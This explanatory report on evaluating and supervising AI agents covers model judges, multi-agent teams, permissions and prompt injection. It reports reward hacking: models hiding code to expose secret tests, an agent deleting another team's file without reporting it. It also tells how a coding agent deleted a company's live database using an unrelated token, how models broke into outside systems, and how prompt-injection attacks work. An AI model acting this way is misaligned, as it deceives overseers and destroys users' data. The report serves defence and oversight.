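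The close match on the older systems was weak evidence that the judge worked. The center had tuned the threshold to produce that total, and a judge can accept the right number of deliverables while choosing the wrong ones. The newer models probably also made work that looked better without being usable, and little of the work used for tuning was like that. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar errors, so a slightly stricter one would not have fixed the problem.

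The center's explanation is that judging a deliverable properly is hard for an agent. The judge has to operate professional software, which is one of the things current agents do worst. A judge that can't reliably open and rotate a 3D model won't discover that the bathroom picture is fake.

The judge did rank the models much as people did, with both newer ones well above the rest. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer could therefore use such a judge to compare two versions of a harness overnight, then have people evaluate only the better one. This is riskier when the versions perform similarly. People put Opus 4.8 about two percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5, and the judge put it less than one point ahead.

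Model judges do better on office work, where the files are easier to read. OpenAI reported that its automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, but warned that the grader could not fully replace them. Even recent models still lag behind human judges on more open-ended questions. In November, models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

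### Reward hacking

An agent that satisfies a check without doing the task is reward hacking. In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Rogero describes an early case. A simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball, but learned to hover in front of it so that a human observer would think it had succeeded.

This behavior follows from how reinforcement learning works. If a coding agent earns a reward by changing a test so that it always passes, training makes it more likely to change tests. Similarly, a customer-service agent trained to maximize its resolution rate might learn to close requests before solving them.

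METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Cheating is common enough to distort results on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. The true share may be higher, since METR could count only the cases it detected. If a model seemed to complete half of such tasks, and at least 16% of those successes involved cheating, its true success rate would be at most 42%.

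One of METR's main measurements is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its result depended heavily on how the cheating was scored. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

Some newer models cheat much less. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). A company choosing a cheap model for unsupervised work should check its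 cheating rate as well as its price.

Gray Swan's definition covers more than tricking a test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

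Low cheating rates on ordinary tasks may not hold for harder ones. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models that did not cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less often in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it.

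Asking an agent not to cheat has not worked well. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero describes, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. When the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate rose to 95%. Models have changed a lot since then, but more recent work also shows that cheating is hard to discourage. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% did.

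It is safer to remove the agent's opportunity to look up answers. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had found a known solution instead of working one out (Cursor's results also appear in Rogero's report). Without internet access, the agent could not have found solutions online. But blocking only some routes may not be enough. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get the same information with other commands.

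A development team can take similar precautions in ordinary work by keeping the final tests where the agent can't read or change them, running them on a clean copy of the code, and having a person review any change the agent made to existing tests. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning can also catch cheating, because models often write that they are looking for a shortcut. But Rogero warns that using what the monitor finds to train the model can teach it to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

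### Which work is cheap to check

METR's *Progress Report* found that agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Its examples are rewriting an existing program, finding security vulnerabilities and making code faster. In each case, the result can be checked without relying on the agent's own account. The new program's output can be compared with the old one's, and a security researcher can try the attack. Lean proofs are also easy to verify when the statement is short enough for a mathematician to read, as are database updates that follow exact rules.

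Other work can be checked automatically only in part. A program can confirm that a financial model's totals add up, but not that its sales forecast is sensible. It can find a contract clause that refers to a missing appendix, but a lawyer has to decide whether the clause protects the client. When the automatic checks pass, reviewers may wrongly assume that the unchecked parts are sound too.

Design, strategy and research planning are the hardest to check, because an expert may need almost as long to judge the work as to do it, or may have to wait months for the outcome. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. If checking the $400 market summary cost $380, a $20 agent would save nothing even if it succeeded every time.

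Companies can often make checking easier by planning for it before the agent starts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people should treat verification as a constraint when they design a delegated task. The accounts clerk with 40 invoices could ask the agent to give the ledger row for every match. A short script could then confirm that all 36 matched rows exist, that the suppliers and amounts agree, and that no two invoices use the same row. It would flag North Quay's differently spelled name for the clerk to check quickly. The clerk could spend the rest of the time on the four invoices that the agent reported as problems, where a careless search is most likely to have missed something.

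## Dividing work among several agents

A developer can give a job to several agents instead of one. A team may finish sooner, read more than fits in one context window, or catch mistakes that a single agent would miss, as critic agents sometimes do. But each agent has only what it has read and what the others pass on, and their messages can leave out a lot.

### Four arrangements

In one arrangement, a lead agent divides the task and starts subagents, each of which does one part in its own context window and reports back. Anthropic's research feature works this way. In a passage Willison quotes, the company explains that subagents explore different aspects of a question at the same time, then condense the most important material for the lead, which doesn't receive the rest.

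Suppose a lead agent gives four subagents ten of the clerk's 40 invoices each. The single agent discovered that the ledger spelled North Quay Print differently because two searches for that supplier came back empty. Now the supplier's two invoices, 9 and 17, go to different subagents, so each subagent gets only one empty result and may accept it. The lead can still notice that both missing invoices are from the same supplier if the subagents report its name, but not if they report only "nine match, one missing".

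Several agents can also attempt the whole task independently. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, four attempts have a 76% chance of at least one success. For a proof, one success is enough because Lean can check which attempt is correct. The clerk could compare four agents' lists and investigate the differences, but if all four agents had searched only by name, their lists would contain the same errors.

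A pipeline passes the work from one specialized agent to the next. One agent might extract the supplier and amount from each invoice, another search the ledger and a third write the report. Each agent hands over its result without the source material. If the first misreads $386.50 as $336.50, the second can't notice, because it never sees the invoice.

Peer agents divide the work and exchange messages without a lead. An agent could ask the others whether they had trouble finding North Quay Print, but this helps only if one of them answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a test of this design on more than 650 programming tasks, chosen because two agents' changes were likely to conflict. The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs, and letting them send messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned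 that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, but the partner overwrote the agent's code anyway. Agents also ignored direct questions and failed to do what they had promised.

### How much time a team can save

If a share p of a job can be split among n agents, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Amdahl's law gives the speedup from dividing part of a job among several agents. If ten agents evenly split 80% of a job, it runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even an unlimited number of agents could not make the job more than five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

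Coordination reduces the gain further. Suppose the job takes one agent ten hours, two of which can't be split. Each of ten subagents needs 15 minutes to read the project files before it starts, and the lead needs six minutes to merge each result. The job then takes 2 + 0.25 + 0.8 + 1 = 4.05 hours, so the team is only about 2.5 times as fast as one agent. Together the agents work 13.5 hours, which makes the job about a third more expensive. With 20 subagents, merging alone would take two hours, and the job would take 4.65 hours.

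### When teams helped and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a lead with subagents, peers that debated, and a hybrid with both a lead and peer messages. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in total. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the computing that a single agent had to itself.

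The table shows average scores across the models. The changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead and subagents) | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | +6% | −11% |
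| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Over all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, which hides very large effects in both directions.

The agents' logs show why teams did better than a single agent on the finance tasks and worse in PlanCraft. In the finance tasks, one subagent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effects on operations, and the lead combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one by one didn't study any of them deeply enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe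 and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. A third agent did the only necessary work, and messages between the agents used up tokens it needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also derived the rule of thumb that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. A stronger agent leaves less room for improvement, but a team still has the overhead of coordination. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

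This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each of those combinations used only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be off by 20 points. WorkBench doesn't fit the rule on average, since peers helped slightly even though a single agent already scored 62.9%. The statistical effect behind the 45% figure was no longer significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six benchmarks. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

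Each attempt also had a budget of only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, which is tiny by today's standards. Developers often use subagents because a task won't fit in one context window, and such short attempts hardly test that advantage. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. The general finding that teams suit work with separable parts is more convincing than the 45% figure, because the logs show how dividing the work helped or hindered the agents.

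### How mistakes spread

The system in this study joined the independent agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the final answer. A lead agent can check its subagents' work first, and peers can challenge each other.

Kim and colleagues used the logs to estimate how much extra work these failures caused. Their "error amplification" factor was 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for a lead with subagents, and 17.2 for independent agents. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks versus 53.4%), so the 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates. The study is poor evidence against independent attempts in general, because a checker that picked out the correct answer would have changed the result.

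Having a lead agent particularly helped teams keep track of facts. Agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in teams with a lead. When agents in a team with a lead could also message each other, failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

More communication also takes more rounds. A single agent needed 7.2 on average, a lead with subagents 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the averages, where n is the number of agents:

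rounds = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 157 rounds for ten agents. With a fixed budget, that would leave each agent very little for the task itself, and Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents. A team with more money could be larger.

### Agents that serve customers

None of those six benchmarks involved a customer. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their team, an orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. Yang and Shi ran each of six fairly small models both as this team and as a single agent. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long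 single-agent conversation needed.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and service, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 12 to 44. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate on telephone support fell from 91.3% for the single agent to 10.7% for the team. In two combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

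About three quarters of the team's loss to the single agent came from conversations that ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for three combinations, the team roughly tied with the single agent in two and still lost by 10 points in the third. In one of the ties, the team used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

The policy advisor was supposed to prevent wrong changes to customer records. The number of conversations that failed because of such changes fell only from 55 to 43 out of 1,950, which could be chance. Failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

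However, the team had a serious design flaw because its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. As a result, 13% of its orders for changes named a tool that did not exist. The database agent carried out only 25% of these orders exactly as written, while the study's plan had required 90%. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share to 72% in a small trial. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this fix, but a better-designed team would probably have lost by less.

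They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each step as the team did, under the same token limit. On telephone support with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. Planning and reviewing therefore didn't lower the success rate there. The team did worse because the work was divided or because the tool descriptions were missing.

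Customer service is hard to divide because the customer supplies information gradually. The lamp shop's customer may mention Friday's move only after the agent has started arranging the replacement. A single agent has the whole conversation in its context when it changes the plan, while a lead agent has to work out which subagents need the new information.

The test left open whether teams hurt more as models get stronger. Yang and Shi point out that a simple comparison exaggerates such a trend, because a single agent that scores low by bad luck makes its model look weaker and the team's advantage look larger. They avoided this by judging each model's strength from its scores on the other two services, but the resulting estimate was too uncertain to settle the question. The results also depended on which model simulated the customers. When a different model played the airline's customers,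 the GPT-5 nano team gained 10 points over the single agent.

### One agent with several skills

A single agent can sometimes replace a team of agents while keeping the team's division of labor. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turns each specialist's instructions into a skill for one agent. According to Li, this works if the steps can happen in sequence and the agents would all have the same history and use the same model. Most pipelines meet these conditions, but teams whose members hold private information do not. Neither do debates and independent attempts, because their value comes from agents thinking separately.

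Li also says a single agent can replace a loop between a writer and a critic, but that agent would lack an independent critic's fresh view.

Li tested the idea with GPT-4o mini on three sets of short problems, replacing three or four model calls with one that went through the same steps. This used 54% fewer tokens on average and took half the time. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics, rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts, and stayed at 100% on programming. The programming result means little, because Li checked only that the code was valid Python, not that it worked. The study shows that some teams of agents waste tokens and time, but none of the tasks involved tools, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a long job.

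A single agent can also have too many skills to choose from. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the right skill more than 90% of the time when they had up to 20, but only about 20% of the time when they had 200. Similar skills caused much of the trouble. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but adding near-duplicates, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum", lowered accuracy sharply. Having GPT-4o mini choose a category first and then a skill within it raised its accuracy in large collections from about 45% to about 84%. Newer models can probably handle far more skills, since they lost little accuracy when Patel and colleagues gave them 128 tools.

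### Two successful teams

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

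The team also used many more tokens. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many as one agent, so the 90.2% combines the benefits of dividing the work and doing more of it. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The service was also more complicated to run. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic had to keep old and new versions running side by side during updates to avoid disrupting agents halfway through a task.

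At the time, Anthropic considered coding harder to divide than research (Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*). Eight months later, one of its researchers had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents, all running Opus 4.6, took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. They processed 2 billion input tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

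Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the later one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, removed the file and started a new session. The agents had no lead agent and sent each other no messages. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

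This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the team was no better than a single agent. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in those files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

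The agents in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) wrote the code without supervision, but they depended on the tests and the harness, which took most of Carlini's effort. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes. Without his GCC test, the agents might have stayed stuck on compiling Linux.

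The compiler still had many faults. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems with the same model but only partly succeeded. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more when agents automate the implementation.

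A compiler is an unusually good project for a team of agents because people have already written a precise specification, large test suites and a working compiler to compare against. Most business software has none of these. Carlini also didn't have one agent run all the sessions in turn, so the project doesn't show whether the team wrote better code than a single agent would have. The team was certainly faster, since one agent would have needed about 32 weeks for the same sessions if all 16 agents ran throughout.

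### Better teams or better models

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that teams of agents will become nearly universal and that developers will train models to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. The Stanford researchers also think that cooperation has to come from training. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, supports this view. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both were told to maximize the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it. A small reward for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate.

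If models are this bad at cooperating, training could improve them a lot. But stronger single models may make many teams unnecessary before that happens. Most of OpenAI's October mathematics results came from one agent with one prompt. Yang and Shi also cite a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat every kind of team given the same thinking budget, except at the smallest budget.

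A single model can also learn from working in a team. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) describes a method in which several models work together and each then trains on the results. The method improved the individual models by 8.0% on average. Teams of the retrained models beat the original teams by 14.9%, so progress in single models and in teams can reinforce each other.

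Teams that make up for a model's weaknesses, for example with a separate planner or policy advisor, will probably become less useful as models improve. Teams that divide up a large search should stay useful longer, because even an excellent model needs time to read thousands of documents. Anthropic's search of DNA databases with about 950 agents is one example. The comparisons at equal budgets are of little use for judging this kind of work, because they don't count the value of finishing sooner.

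Most jobs should start with a single agent. Before trying a team, a company should give one agent the team's whole token budget, since the extra tokens alone may bring the same improvement. If it then divides the work, it should choose parts that can be tested separately. In the invoicing program's move to a new database, one agent could design the new tables, which everything else depends on. Subagents could then convert 30 separate reports, each checked against the old program's output. The refund program and the monthly report should stay with the same agent, because a change to one can break the other.

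## Permissions, approvals and damage

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. The agent came from the coding company Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the chain of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

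The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation.

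The deleted volume held the live data. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the staging and production volumes had the same name. Crane was watching during the deletion, which took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the database, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

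PocketOS had relied partly on written instructions. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Models can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, so its answer is weak evidence of why it acted. But a rule in a prompt can't prevent an action the way withholding a password can, because the rule is only text for the model to read.

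### Six chances to stop the deletion

| What happened | What could have stopped it or undone it |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | A separate reviewer that blocks destructive actions the user didn't ask for |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | An isolated environment with only the files for the task |
| The token opened the whole account | A token that can only manage web addresses |
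| Railway asked for no confirmation | A confirmation that only a person can give |
| The deletion took effect at once | A waiting period before permanent deletion |
| The backups disappeared too | Backups in another place, under another login |

Restricting a credential takes little effort but is easy to get wrong. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the setup made it easy to end up with too much access. Even a narrower token might not have helped, because Railway's ordinary tokens can be limited to certain projects but not to certain actions. A token for managing the live site's web addresses could probably have deleted the site's data too.

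An isolated environment, or sandbox, also protects against forgotten tokens. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the Codex sandbox determines where the agent can write files and whether it can use the network, while separate approval rules determine when it must ask for approval. If a sandbox had blocked the PocketOS agent's network access to Railway, the agent could have found the token without deleting anything.

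A confirmation step gives no protection if the agent can click the "confirm" button itself, so Crane wants services to send the confirmation request to a person by text message or email.

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. The company has since added the same delay to those deletions. A waiting period is especially useful because nobody has to foresee the particular mistake. It can also make some other actions reversible, such as sending an email, if the message is held for ten minutes before it goes out.

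Spending limits stop slower damage, such as an agent that repeats a failing task all night or starts hundreds of subagents. They would not have protected PocketOS, because one deletion request costs almost nothing. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) recommends limiting time, tokens, the number of attempts and the number of agents working in parallel.

Logs don't prevent damage either, but they show what the agent changed and so what needs repair. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 20% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents logged or audited the agents' actions.

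### Prompt injection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, obey hostile instructions in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. The PocketOS agent took too much initiative when it used the token, and apparently also misjudged which data the volume held.

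Security researchers call such hostile instructions prompt injection. Suppose one of the clerk's 40 invoices contains a line telling any AI system to send the company's ledger to an outside address. The harness puts this line into the same prompt as the clerk's request, and the model receives both as tokens. Developers train models to give the user's request priority, but training does not guarantee this, so some wordings may still get the model to follow the hostile line.

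An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads. A programming agent, for example, is supposed to follow the setup guide in a project's files. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a guide that tells the agent to install a helper package before running the tests, and the package steals the user's data. Installing packages is ordinary programming work, and Willison doubts that an automatic reviewer could catch this.

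The invoice agent could not send the ledger anywhere, because none of its four tools can send data out. At worst, the planted line could make it misreport an invoice. Stealing data requires private information, hostile text and a way to send the information out, so removing any one prevents it. Willison favors designs like this, which give the agent no access to data or tools that could do harm.

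When a job needs all three, a developer can keep them apart. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Kravchenko and colleagues in which a temporary branch of the agent reads the untrusted text and passes on only a checked result in a fixed format, such as a supplier and an amount. The main agent never receives the text, so an instruction to send the ledger could not get through, though a false amount still could.

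Anthropic uses two filters in Claude Code's auto mode, a setting in which a second model approves or blocks actions so the user doesn't have to. One filter scans files, web pages and tool results, and adds a warning to any text that looks like an attack. The other filter, the approving model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the text the agent has read, so malicious text in a file can't reach it directly.

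Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves. The attacks were tuned to defeat an older model, Opus 4.7, and a determined attacker would tune them to the current one.

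Less than three weeks after Anthropic published these results, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic replied that such a filter can't be expected to catch a deliberate series of steps that each look harmless. The company considers operating system isolation and network traffic controls the real barrier.

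### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions up to early 2026, when the product asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for beginners.

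The median turn lasted 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to about 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks people had been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle.

Anthropic also sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. Monitoring can work when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it didn't help Crane, who had only nine seconds to intervene.

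Most agent actions could do little lasting damage. Among nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, about 8,000 (0.8%) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls but often could not distinguish real actions from tests.

By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic.

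### Approving without reading

Claude Code users who leave permission checks on approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

An experiment described by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones.

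Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made refusals rarer, but most testers approved the command even when fresh. They worked in a practice environment with none of their own work at risk, so developers are probably more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a result that favors auto mode.

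Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for careless approvals, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

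Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

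Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that users who keep approving an agent's requests may be doing so out of fatigue. Software that treats these approvals as a lasting preference could give the agent permissions the user never really considered.

### Review by a second model

OpenAI's version of auto mode is Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no review. Previously, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. After four of those rejections, the agent finds a safer way to continue, so only three questions reach a person.

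The reviewer is separate because the working agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, and it may treat a permission check as an obstacle. Both companies' reviewers are supposed to block an agent that searches for other credentials. Either might have stopped the PocketOS agent before it found the token.

Both also make mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent took too much initiative. Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases in an early test, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't given it permission to overwrite the branch's shared history.

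Auto mode also did better in real work, though this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Users could instead write their own rules in advance. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules they wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or letting a model decide.

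### Care during computer use

The models themselves have become more careful. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehavior. The rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, so adding a reviewer to the older model reduced bad outcomes nearly as much as switching to the newer model.

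OpenAI, which sells Astra, designed and ran this test. The rates don't predict how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the tasks were unusually risky and the test left out some of the protections that users normally have. If OpenAI picked tasks on which its older models had failed, the improvement would look larger than it is.

In a separate test with very hard or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Yet in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes it harder to detect bad intentions before the model acts on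 them.

### Which decisions to leave to people

Some companies seem to have become more cautious about removing human approval. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, and the share who expected to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

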